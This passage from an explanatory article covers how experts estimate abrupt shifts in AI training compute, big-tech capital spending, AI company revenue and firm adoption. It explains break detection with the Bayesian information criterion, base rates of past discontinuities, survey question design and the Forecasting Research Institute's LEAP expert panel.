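# Expert estimates of sudden changes in AI compute, spending and adoption

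## The quantities, the forecasters and the basic terms

The computation used to train the largest AI language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Suppose someone asks a forecaster at the end of 2026 how large the biggest training run will be three years later. If fivefold growth continues, the run will be 125 times as large as the biggest one at the end of 2026. If growth drops to two and a half times a year after the first year, it will be about 31 times as large. The forecast therefore depends on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that fivefold growth will end, and that probability can't be calculated from the past growth rate.

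There are reasons to give a fair amount of probability to a slowdown in the growth of training compute in the coming year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs that grow twice as fast as the supply of chips must either use a rising share of that supply or last longer, and both have limits. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI also argues that once the top developers hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. However, developers who can no longer lengthen their runs could use more chips for each one. Given these facts, reasonable people could put the probability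 of a slowdown in the coming year at 10% or at 40%.

Forecasts of AI commonly rest on four quantities: the training compute of the largest run, the capital expenditure of the big technology companies, the revenue of the AI companies, and adoption by firms and users. An estimate of how likely any of them is to depart from its current trend depends first on how well that trend is known, which varies considerably among the four.

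### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed for the same result, so it also rises when algorithms improve. The figures here are for training compute, with no adjustment for better algorithms.

Nearly all compute figures are outside estimates, and most forecasters take them from Epoch AI. When a developer discloses enough about a model, Epoch AI calculates the compute directly. Otherwise, it infers a language model's compute from its scores on standard benchmarks. This method is reasonable, but it can hide a change in the trend because it assumes that reaching a given score still takes about as much computation as it used to. If a developer found a way to reach the same score with less, the estimate would be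 too high, and a real slowdown in compute could go unnoticed for a while.

Epoch AI gives the fivefold annual growth rate a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, which compounds over three years to between 64-fold and 216-fold. As of July 2026, the largest run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 had come out a year earlier, so the trend implied a run of about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by then. It is hard to tell from the public record whether the largest runs had stopped growing at the old rate or someone had done a bigger one without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate its size.

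The usual way of plotting the series makes this harder still. The writer Dror Poleg publishes a chart, built on Epoch AI's data, of the largest training run up to each month. The line can never fall. If growth ended, it would go flat, just as it does between record runs. Poleg also warns that recent estimates may change.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

People quote growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, and it is easy to go from one to the other. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months. A year holds 12 / 5.2 ≈ 2.3 such periods, so the yearly factor is

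2^(12 / 5.2) ≈ 5.

For the chips sold each quarter, with a doubling time of nine months, the same sum gives 2^(12 / 9) ≈ 2.5.

Charts of such quantities mostly use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the page represent multiplication by equal factors. On Poleg's chart each unit is a factor of ten. Steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so fivefold growth each year gives a slope of log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7. If growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the slope would drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and the line would bend. A one-off jump in the level, with the same growth rate before and after, would appear as a step. Both changes are hard to see on an ordinary scale, because exponential growth looks almost flat for years and then shoots up, wherever the chart ends.

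### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets. For the companies in question, this is now mostly data centres and the chips inside them, though Amazon's total, for example, also includes warehouses. Capex is the best documented of the four quantities because listed companies must report it every quarter.

Most counts of capital spending (capex) cover Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier, and at over $515 billion for the first nine months. An article on the Turkish site hisse.net, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), gives $496.7 billion for the same companies and months, up about 93%. The Turkish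 figure covers purchases of property and equipment, and the gap may come from leased equipment, which some companies include in their headline capex. The $18 billion difference hardly affects whether spending has doubled, but it could decide a forecasting question that resolves on whether the total passes $500 billion.

Companies also publish guidance, which states how much they expect to spend. At the end of October, the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 was between $720 billion and $740 billion. Subtracting what they had already spent leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Delays can lower guidance even when a company still wants to spend as much. Microsoft had just lowered its figure by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

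By the Turkish count, the four companies took in $498 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly what they spent on assets. A year earlier, the cash had exceeded the spending by $144 billion. If capex keeps growing faster than cash from operations, the companies will have to draw on reserves or raise outside money to sustain that growth.

### Revenue

Booked revenue is what a company has earned in a past period under accounting rules. A run rate is a recent month's revenue times twelve, or a recent quarter's times four. When a business is growing fast, its run rate is much higher than its booked revenue for the past year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Its booked revenue for that year was $4.59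 billion. Both figures can be right because the run rate is based only on revenue at the end of the year, while booked revenue covers the whole year.

Until recently, outsiders had to judge revenue mostly from run rates. In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger (2025) declined to use them because companies announce a run rate in some months and not in others, and presumably choose the good ones. He looked for annual revenue instead, but his sources put Anthropic's 2024 figure anywhere between $200 million and $1 billion. Anthropic has since disclosed its revenue in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It rose about ninefold in 2024 and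 about twelvefold in 2025.

The "current growth rate" depends heavily on the period measured, as the latest disclosed quarter shows. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic booked $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year before. That is a twelvefold increase over the year, but quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, which would amount to a little under fivefold if it continued for a year. The same filing can therefore be cited to argue that the boom is intact or that it has broken.

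OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not yet gone public, and its figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the $10 billion figure, which was almost three times that of a year earlier, to one unnamed person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before. Multiplying the third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion. The two figures are consistent if sales rose during the quarter and September was by far the best month.

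OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures can't simply be added together because, as The Straits Times notes, the companies calculate revenue differently. This is partly a difference between gross and net accounting. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer can report the full price as revenue and treat the cloud company's share as a cost (gross), or report only what is left after that share (net). According to Futurum Group, Anthropic's gross method makes its headline figures larger than those of companies that report net. Epoch AI fitted a longer-term trend to each company's revenue run rate and estimated growth of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold a year for Anthropic. Its data came mainly from press reports and ended before mid-2026.

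### Adoption

Adoption is the share of firms, or the number of people, using AI. Its measurement depends more on the exact question asked than that of the other three quantities. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 employers every two weeks, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the answers by firm size. In October 2026, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was between 21% and 24%.

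The share of the largest firms that reported using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to 30% five months later, but most of that rise probably came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", which is far broader, so Willison leaves a gap between the two series in his chart. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Nobody could know at the time whether the new term would affect the answers.

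Whether most firms are found to use AI depends on the survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. This need not contradict the Census Bureau's figure, because the Bureau asks about only a two-week period and samples only American firms.

Figures for individual users come from the companies. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet announced a billion users for its Gemini models, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. The two totals cannot be compared without knowing whether Alphabet counted weekly users, monthly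 users or everyone who had ever used the models.

Adoption also differs from the other quantities because it cannot exceed 100%. A share of 41% cannot grow fivefold, and its growth must slow as it nears that limit, even if nothing goes wrong. Percentage points gained per year therefore describe changes in adoption better than yearly growth factors do.

### Priors, medians, quantiles and calibration

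A prior is the probability a forecaster gives to an outcome before the next data arrive. In the opening case, the priors are the 10% and 40% probabilities of a slowdown, which the results of the next few training runs should raise or lower.

The median of a forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

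A quantile forecast pairs a value with the probability that the outcome will be no higher. If a forecaster's 95th percentile for next year's capex is $1.2 trillion (an invented figure), the forecaster sees a 5% chance that capex will exceed that amount.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

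The 90% interval of four to six for the growth of training compute measures uncertainty about how fast compute *has* grown and is not a quantile forecast. Epoch AI warns that the intervals on its revenue fits reflect noise in the data and are not all-things-considered forecasts, and the same applies here. A forecaster could be quite sure of the past growth rate and still expect it to end next year.

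### Who makes the forecasts

AI specialists, the people who build or study the models, know the technical constraints best. They may know that a new training method needs far more computation, or that training runs cannot usefully get much longer, months before this appears in any data series. Few have reason to know how data centres get their financing. Economists do, and they can compare AI with earlier investment booms and technologies. An economist who saw capex catching up with operating cash would think of what happened to other industries at that point.

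Market analysts follow the listed companies and their suppliers every quarter, so they are well placed to see whether a cut in Microsoft's guidance comes from late deliveries. But their work mostly covers the next year or two, which makes it less useful for judging whether a growth rate will last until 2030.

Company insiders see contracts and budgets before anyone else. For example, Nolan could report that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, only after the company disclosed it in its filing. But insiders at a company that is raising money also have a motive to sound confident about growth in public, whatever the company's own budget assumes.

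Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They usually have no private information about AI, but they are practiced at estimating the probability of unlikely events, and they habitually check how often comparable trends have broken before considering what is special about the current one. It is unclear whether this makes up for knowing less about chips, since forecasters of several kinds have missed large changes in these quantities before.

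The surveyed firms are customers for AI, and their managers know whether the company will buy AI tools for all its staff next year or let a trial lapse. Several thousand such answers provide information about demand that analysts could not get from the sellers' accounts. But each manager knows little about other firms' plans, and will probably learn of a shortage of computing power only when prices rise.

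## What counts as an abrupt shift

An abrupt shift is a jump in a quantity's level, or a lasting change in its growth rate, that is too large to be explained by the quantity's usual variation. The break is the date the shift begins. Without a shared definition, two forecasters who both give a 20% chance to a sudden change in AI spending may be forecasting different events. Each could have in mind a jump, a slowdown, an outright fall or a pause of a few months, and these lead to very different levels of spending three years later.

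### Four kinds of change

The differences are easiest to write down on a logarithmic scale. Let y(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the quantity at time t, in years. Steady growth gives a straight line,

y(t) = a + bt,

where a is the starting level and b the slope, which is 0.7 for fivefold yearly growth. After a break at time T, the series follows a different formula.

| Change | Formula after the break | Example, starting from fivefold yearly growth |
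|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | y(t) = a + bt + d | d = 1: the quantity jumps tenfold, then grows fivefold a year as before |
| Lasting change in growth rate | y(t) = a + bt + c(t − T) | c = −0.3: growth falls to 2.5-fold a year |
| Reversal | the same, with b + c below zero | c = −1: the quantity halves every year |
| Temporary interruption of w years | y(t) = a + bT until T + w, then a + b(t − w) | w = 0.5: growth stops for six months, then resumes at the old rate |

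An interruption counts as an abrupt shift if the companies resume growth at the old pace without catching up. The series then stays below its old line by b × w, which amounts to a downward jump. For example, six months without growth would leave training compute 2.2 times lower than it would otherwise have been. If the companies do catch up, the series returns to its old line and nothing has shifted. A temporary burst of growth amounts to an upward jump, because it leaves the series on a higher parallel line.

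Adoption can't exceed 100%, but the same formulas work if y(t) is the adoption share in percentage points. Near 0% or 100%, a better choice for y(t) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share as a fraction.

The usual variation is the scatter of past observations around the fitted line, and it differs greatly between the quantities. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training compute figures for 123 notable AI models. A single exponential explained about 70% of the variation between 2010 and 2022. Epoch AI's exponential fits explained 99% of the variation in OpenAI's revenue run rate and 98% in Anthropic's. Three times the expected value is therefore unremarkable for a notable model's compute but would be extraordinary for either company's revenue. A forecasting question can instead use a fixed threshold,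 such as the threefold acceleration in a 2025 survey of experts.

### Steady growth, however fast

Steady exponential growth is never an abrupt shift under this definition, however fast it is. Suppose a company's revenue starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold a year. It rises by $9 billion in the first year and $90 billion in the second, so the second year looks like a sudden jump on an ordinary chart. On the logarithmic scale, the line rises by exactly 1 each year, so extending the existing trend would have predicted both increases.

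The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, has grown faster each year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates together and finds growth of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, up to August 2026, a pace of 7.5-fold a year. The slope on the logarithmic scale rose from 0.49 to 0.67 and then to 0.88. A rise of this size might count as an abrupt shift if it lasts, whereas constant growth would not have counted, even at 7.5-fold a year.

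You and Bye are unsure that the growth of 2026 will last. They compare it with the growth that followed the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. The growth of 2026 may also be a burst, which they suggest began when coding agents became good enough for many more uses, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

### How to detect a break

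The usual method fits two models to the logarithms of the data. The first is a straight line with two parameters, a and b. The second is two lines joined at a break, and it has four parameters because the fitting procedure also chooses c, the change in slope, and T, the time of the break. The second model can never fit worse than the first, because setting c = 0 turns it into a single line. A better fit therefore isn't evidence of a break until the comparison adjusts for the two extra parameters.

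The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n.

Here n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the observations and the fitted line, and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 20 observations, two extra parameters add 2 ln 20 ≈ 6 to the BIC, so the joined lines are preferred only if they reduce RSS by more than about 26%.

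A difference in BIC converts roughly into a likelihood ratio, e^(difference / 2), which compares how well the two models fit the data after the penalty. A difference of six points gives a ratio of about 20 to 1.

Epoch AI applied the method to training compute, with data up to May 2024. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, two joined exponentials, with growth slowing in early 2018, beat a single exponential by 38 points. Much of that lead came from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with exceptionally large training runs. Without them, the lead was 21 points, which still corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1, and compute grew 4.2-fold a year after the break instead of 3.3-fold. Across all 333 notable models, however, the single exponential won by 6 points, so there was no clear break.

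The date of a break is usually less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo models and refitted the top-ten trend to random resamples of the data, the break mostly fell between October 2016 and August 2019. Epoch AI has also published two dates for a speed-up in its index of AI capabilities. One analysis dates it to April 2024, while another page starts the faster trend with the first reasoning models that September.

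BIC can also indicate a break where there is none. The fitting procedure tries many dates and keeps the best, so random variation is more likely to look like a break. The formula above also treats observations as independent, but monthly run rates are not, because most customers who sign up in one month are still paying in the next. Twenty monthly run rates therefore contain less information than twenty independent measurements.

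Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test on benchmark results. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They also dropped observations to see whether the best predictor changed. This test exposes a bend that fits past data but doesn't predict later results. However, it requires data from after the break, which are scarce when the suspected break is recent.

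### The break in Anthropic's revenue

Epoch AI met this difficulty in its revenue analysis, which is undated but was online by 20 February 2026, when gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026), a blog post, summarised it. Epoch AI used Anthropic's revenue run rates from when the company first reported $1 billion. A single exponential gave growth of tenfold a year, with a 90% interval of eightfold to twelvefold. Two joined exponentials placed a break in July 2025 and gave growth of sevenfold a year afterwards.

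The likelihood ratio favoured the break by 7 to 1, which Epoch AI called "weak evidence". That is a BIC difference of about 4 points, compared with 21 for the slowdown in the largest models' compute. A forecaster who had given a break a 10% chance should then have raised it to about 44%.

From Anthropic's run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, sevenfold yearly growth gives

9 × 7^(5/12) ≈ $20 billion

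by the end of May 2026, and tenfold growth gives about $23 billion. The reported run rate that month was over $47 billion. By the end of July it was $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), when the two trends would have given $28 billion and $34 billion. Both forecasts were far too low, and the one that allowed for the break was worse.

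Growth may really have slowed in the second half of 2025, and the later figures don't rule that out. But the estimate of sevenfold growth relied on about seven months of run rates, and any slowdown did not last. You and Bye report that the run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Under the definition above, what happened in July 2025 was at most a temporary slowdown, and no statistical test could have established that in February 2026.

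The same caution applies to the boom that followed. If the $47 billion figure describes the end of May, growth from then to the end of July returned to about sevenfold a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which Nolan took from the company's share-sale filing, comes to $68 billion a year, hardly more than the run rate reported for the end of July. An analyst could easily fit a new break at that point.

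However, part of the bend could come from mixing two kinds of figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* points out that second-quarter revenue implied a yearly pace of only about $46 billion. It adds that the higher run-rate figure came from an unnamed source and reflected the steepest recent part of the curve. If that figure was somewhat too high, growth will seem to have stopped in August even if it continued. Forecasters therefore have reason to widen their range when such a series bends in its last half-year, but only weak reason to move their median.

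### Three hard cases

**A broader survey question.** The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose gradually for two years, then went from about 10% to 17% late in 2025. That November the Bureau widened its question from production to any business function, so the two figures are not comparable and do not establish a jump in the level of adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the increase to firms that used AI in marketing, administration or finance and could now report it. European surveys support this explanation. On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production.

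Later data also support the view that the new question wording explains the jump. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. A real surge would probably have continued for longer. The change in the question therefore starts a new series, and an analyst should look for breaks only within each series. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes the new wording under its chart of the survey.

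Joining the two series with a conversion factor doesn't work well. The European relationship would have predicted that about 45% of American firms used AI for some purpose in October 2025, far above the 17% that the new question found. A change of weighting can also shift the published figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A forecasting question that resolves on the published percentage could resolve as if adoption had jumped when only the survey's methods had changed, so forecasters have to predict those changes as well as firms' use of AI.

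**A smaller flagship model.** GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. This was a fall for OpenAI's flagship models but not for the largest training run at any company, because xAI had released Grok 4, which used more compute, a month before GPT-5. OpenAI's flagship series is too irregular for one fall to mean much. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to five flagship GPT models in 2024, it estimated that training compute grew 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to 63-fold.

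Growth in compute seemed to stall between 2017 and 2020, mostly because the largest model of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, was far above the trend. The largest model of 2020, GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that concluded that growth had stalled. But growth of fourfold a year from GPT-3 would have put the largest model of December 2023 at 4×10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10^25 for Gemini Ultra, which was released that month. GPT-5 is weak evidence of an abrupt shift, and would be part of one if the next training runs of several developers also fell well below the trend.

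Suppose a developer stops all training for two weeks and then resumes at the old pace. With fivefold yearly growth, the pause leaves its training compute about 6% lower than it would have been. Sevilla and colleagues expect most estimates of a model's compute to be accurate only within a factor of about two, so nobody outside the company could detect the difference. A pause would have to last about five months, one doubling time, to lower compute by a factor of two. A two-week pause every year would reduce yearly growth from fivefold to 4.7-fold, well within the interval of fourfold to sixfold around the current trend.

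A lasting limit can at first have a smaller effect than such a pause. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If developers did nothing to compensate, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. For the first two months, this would reduce training compute by less than the two-week pause would. After two years, training compute would be about half what the past trend implied. This would count as an abrupt shift even if people expected it, because the definition compares the series with its past trend, not with expectations.

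### How often breaks occur

The yearly break probability is the chance that an abrupt shift begins in a given year, if none has begun before. The simplest estimate divides the number of past breaks by the number of years observed. If that probability p is the same every year, the chance of at least one break within m years is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Sevilla and colleagues divide the history of training compute into three eras. Compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. Around 2010, the doubling time fell to about six months as deep learning spread, a lasting change in growth rate. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train a separate group of models with roughly a hundred times as much compute as the rest, a jump in level. Two breaks in 70 years is a base rate of about 3% a year.

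The break probability depends heavily on the year the count starts. A count from 2012 leaves out one break and six decades in which there were no others. Many people date the deep learning era from that year, when the image-recognition network AlexNet won a well-known competition. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the start of the era but find that the choice hardly affects their growth rates.

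| Training compute of | Source | Period | Breaks | Yearly break probability | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2022 | 2 | 3% | 8% |
| Notable models | Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–2022 | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| The ten largest models to date | Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | 1 | 7% | 19% |
| Notable models | Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | 0 | 6% | 17% |

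The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of breaks and two to the number of years, because a break is still possible after fourteen years without one. The same rule would raise the second row from 10% to 17%, so one decade of data leaves a lot of room for judgement.

The number of breaks is also open to dispute. Sevilla and colleagues describe another reading of their data with no jump in 2015, in which compute follows a single trend, doubling every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months after that. They favour the version with separate trends for large-scale and ordinary models but say they are not confident in that division.

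A starting probability of 5–10% a year seems reasonable for training compute. Companies have paid for the largest runs for the past decade, and conditions in 1960 have little bearing on what they will do next. A forecaster who puts the chance of a slowdown in the coming year at 40% is therefore relying mainly on present constraints, such as slower growth in chip supply.

A much wider class of cases gives a much lower number. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. For example, if a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Jumps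 of at least 100 years counted as large. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, clear-cut jumps a year, or 0.1%.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even so, 0.1% would be a poor estimate of the yearly probability of a break in AI, because the threshold is far too high for anything that grows this fast. The size of a jump in years of progress is d / b. At fivefold growth a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about ten million, and a hundred years is a factor of 10^70. Even AI Impacts' smaller category starts at ten years of progress, and the hundredfold jump of 2015 was worth only about three years of growth at the rate of the time.

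The count also depends on how widely people search, and the annual rate depends on how they average. An earlier AI Impacts page listed about five verified jumps of more than ten years. The wider search found 88, though only 20 stood out clearly from the previous trend. Pooling the years from all the trends gives a rate of about 0.02% a year instead of 0.1%, because some of the series include thousands of years with hardly any data.

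In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that the 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The largest training run is perhaps more like the largest ship than like the output of a whole industry, which would suggest a higher probability of a jump than the overall average. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in one of the AI series should also make a new growth rate more likely.

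Revenue has too short a history to show how often abrupt shifts occur. The combined growth factor of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about half in 2025 and by more than half again in 2026. There has been a break every year if changes of that size count, but none if the growth factor has to triple. Another approach is to compare them with other technology companies, whose growth, according to You and Bye, typically slows from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and eventually to 20–30%. That pattern suggests a large slowdown is very likely at some point. But it could happen gradually, with growth never falling by more than its usual variation in a single year. A forecaster who had given an abrupt shift a low probability would then have been right about the shift but still badly wrong about revenue.

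## How experts are asked for their estimates

Whether researchers learn what people believe about abrupt shifts depends on the form of their questions. For example, one forecaster may expect AI revenue growth to fade over several years, while another expects it to stop suddenly within a single year. If a survey asks both only for their best guess of revenue in 2029, they could easily give the same answer.

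### Five forms of question

AI forecasting surveys mostly use the forms below, applied here to the revenue of an AI company.

| Form | Example | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles at a date | What revenue for 2029 do you give a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of not being exceeded? | How revenue gets there |
| Probability of crossing a threshold | How likely is revenue above $10 billion in 2029? | How far above, and by what path |
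| Year of first crossing | By what year is there an even chance that revenue has passed $10 billion? | Whether it stays there |
| Forecast conditional on a scenario | What will revenue be in 2029 if the supply of chips stops growing? | How likely the scenario is |
| Forecast of other panelists' answers | What share of this panel will say in 2029 that the AI boom has ended? | What the forecaster personally expects |

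The year of first crossing can give a yearly probability if forecasters name more than one date. An example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025 the institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked when three companies with at most five employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. For someone who gave both answers, the chance in each of the five years between, if it had not happened before, averages

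1 − (0.50 / 0.95)^(1/5) ≈ 12%.

A survey could ask in the same way when the big technology companies' capital spending will first fall from one year to the next. The answers would convert directly into a probability of a fall for each year.

### Why a 95th percentile does not reveal a belief about shifts

In an invented example, a company has yearly revenue of $100 million and only one year of history, in which its revenue tripled. Three forecasters estimate its yearly revenue three years from now. All of them give a median of about $2.7 billion and a 95th percentile of about $21.6 billion, 216 times the present figure.

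Ana thinks one year of data is too little to establish the growth rate. She expects steady growth, but her 90% interval for the rate runs from 1.5-fold to sixfold a year. Growing sixfold a year for three years would be a 216-fold increase (6³).

Ben has seen the company's contracts and is confident that revenue will triple each year, but he sees a 10% chance that a phone maker will put the product on all its handsets at some point in the three years. That would multiply revenue by eight on top of the yearly tripling, for total growth of 3³ × 8 = 216 times. His 95th percentile is 216 because it falls in the middle of the 10% of cases in which this happens.

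Chloe also trusts the threefold rate but sees a 10% chance that it will soon double permanently. The doubled rate would again give 6³ = 216.

Ana expects no abrupt shift, Ben thinks a jump in level is possible, and Chloe thinks a lasting change in the growth rate is possible. Revenue after six years will be about 5,800 times the present figure if Ben's jump happens, and about 47,000 times if Chloe's faster growth happens.

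Asking for more quantiles helps only a little. Suppose Ben thinks that, without a jump, revenue has a two-in-three chance of ending up within about 25% of its trend. His 75th percentile is then $3.4 billion and Ana's is $6.3 billion, so the survey would show that he is more confident than she is. But his 75th percentile would be $3.2 billion if he thought a jump impossible, so his 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles alone would hardly show that he sees a one-in-ten chance of an eightfold jump. A threshold question doesn't separate him from Ana either, because she gives revenue above $10 billion a 15% chance and he gives it 10%.

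The following questions would separate all three:

1. If no abrupt shift begins in the next three years, by what factor will revenue grow each year? Give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.
2. How likely is an upward shift to begin in the first year? If none has begun by then, how likely is one in the second year, and likewise in the third? Answer the same questions for a downward shift.
3. If a shift begins, how likely is it to be a jump in level, after which growth returns to its old rate? How likely is a lasting change in the growth rate?
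4. How large would the jump be, and what would the new growth rate be? Give your 50th and 95th percentiles for each.
5. What will revenue be in one, three and six years? Give your 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

Ana would give a wide range in question 1 and probabilities near zero in question 2. Ben would give a narrow range in question 1 and about 3.5% for each year in question 2, and would say in question 3 that he has a jump in mind. Chloe would put her 10% in the first year and choose a lasting change. Question 5 is a check on the first four answers, which already imply a distribution for revenue. If the answer to question 5 differs greatly from that distribution, the researcher can ask the forecaster which to believe.

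Scoring the answers is harder. If revenue grows sixfold next year, it may never be clear from the data whether growth changed, as Chloe thought possible, or had been faster all along, as Ana thought possible. The questions also take a long time to answer, and would fill a whole monthly survey of the kind described next.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that FRI launched in June 2025 and plans to survey every month for at least three years. In the first three surveys, 339 experts answered at least once: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400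 members of the American public.

The people who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline. Among the experts who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI gives more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, and says that doing so hardly changes the results. The weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how strongly people felt about AI before they were invited.

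Each wave has a theme and five or six questions. The first was about general progress in AI, the second about science and the third about adoption and social effects. The fourth included companies' values and the capacity of data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, and the number completing a survey had dropped by 23% since the first wave. FRI did not repeat a question from the first wave until the eighth, which is reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Unlike surveying a new sample each year, repeating a question can show whether the same people have changed their minds.

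Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. There are also prizes for accuracy, based on scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. Probabilities get a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a quantile forecast q at probability level τ and an outcome x, the penalty is

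τ(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if x is below q.

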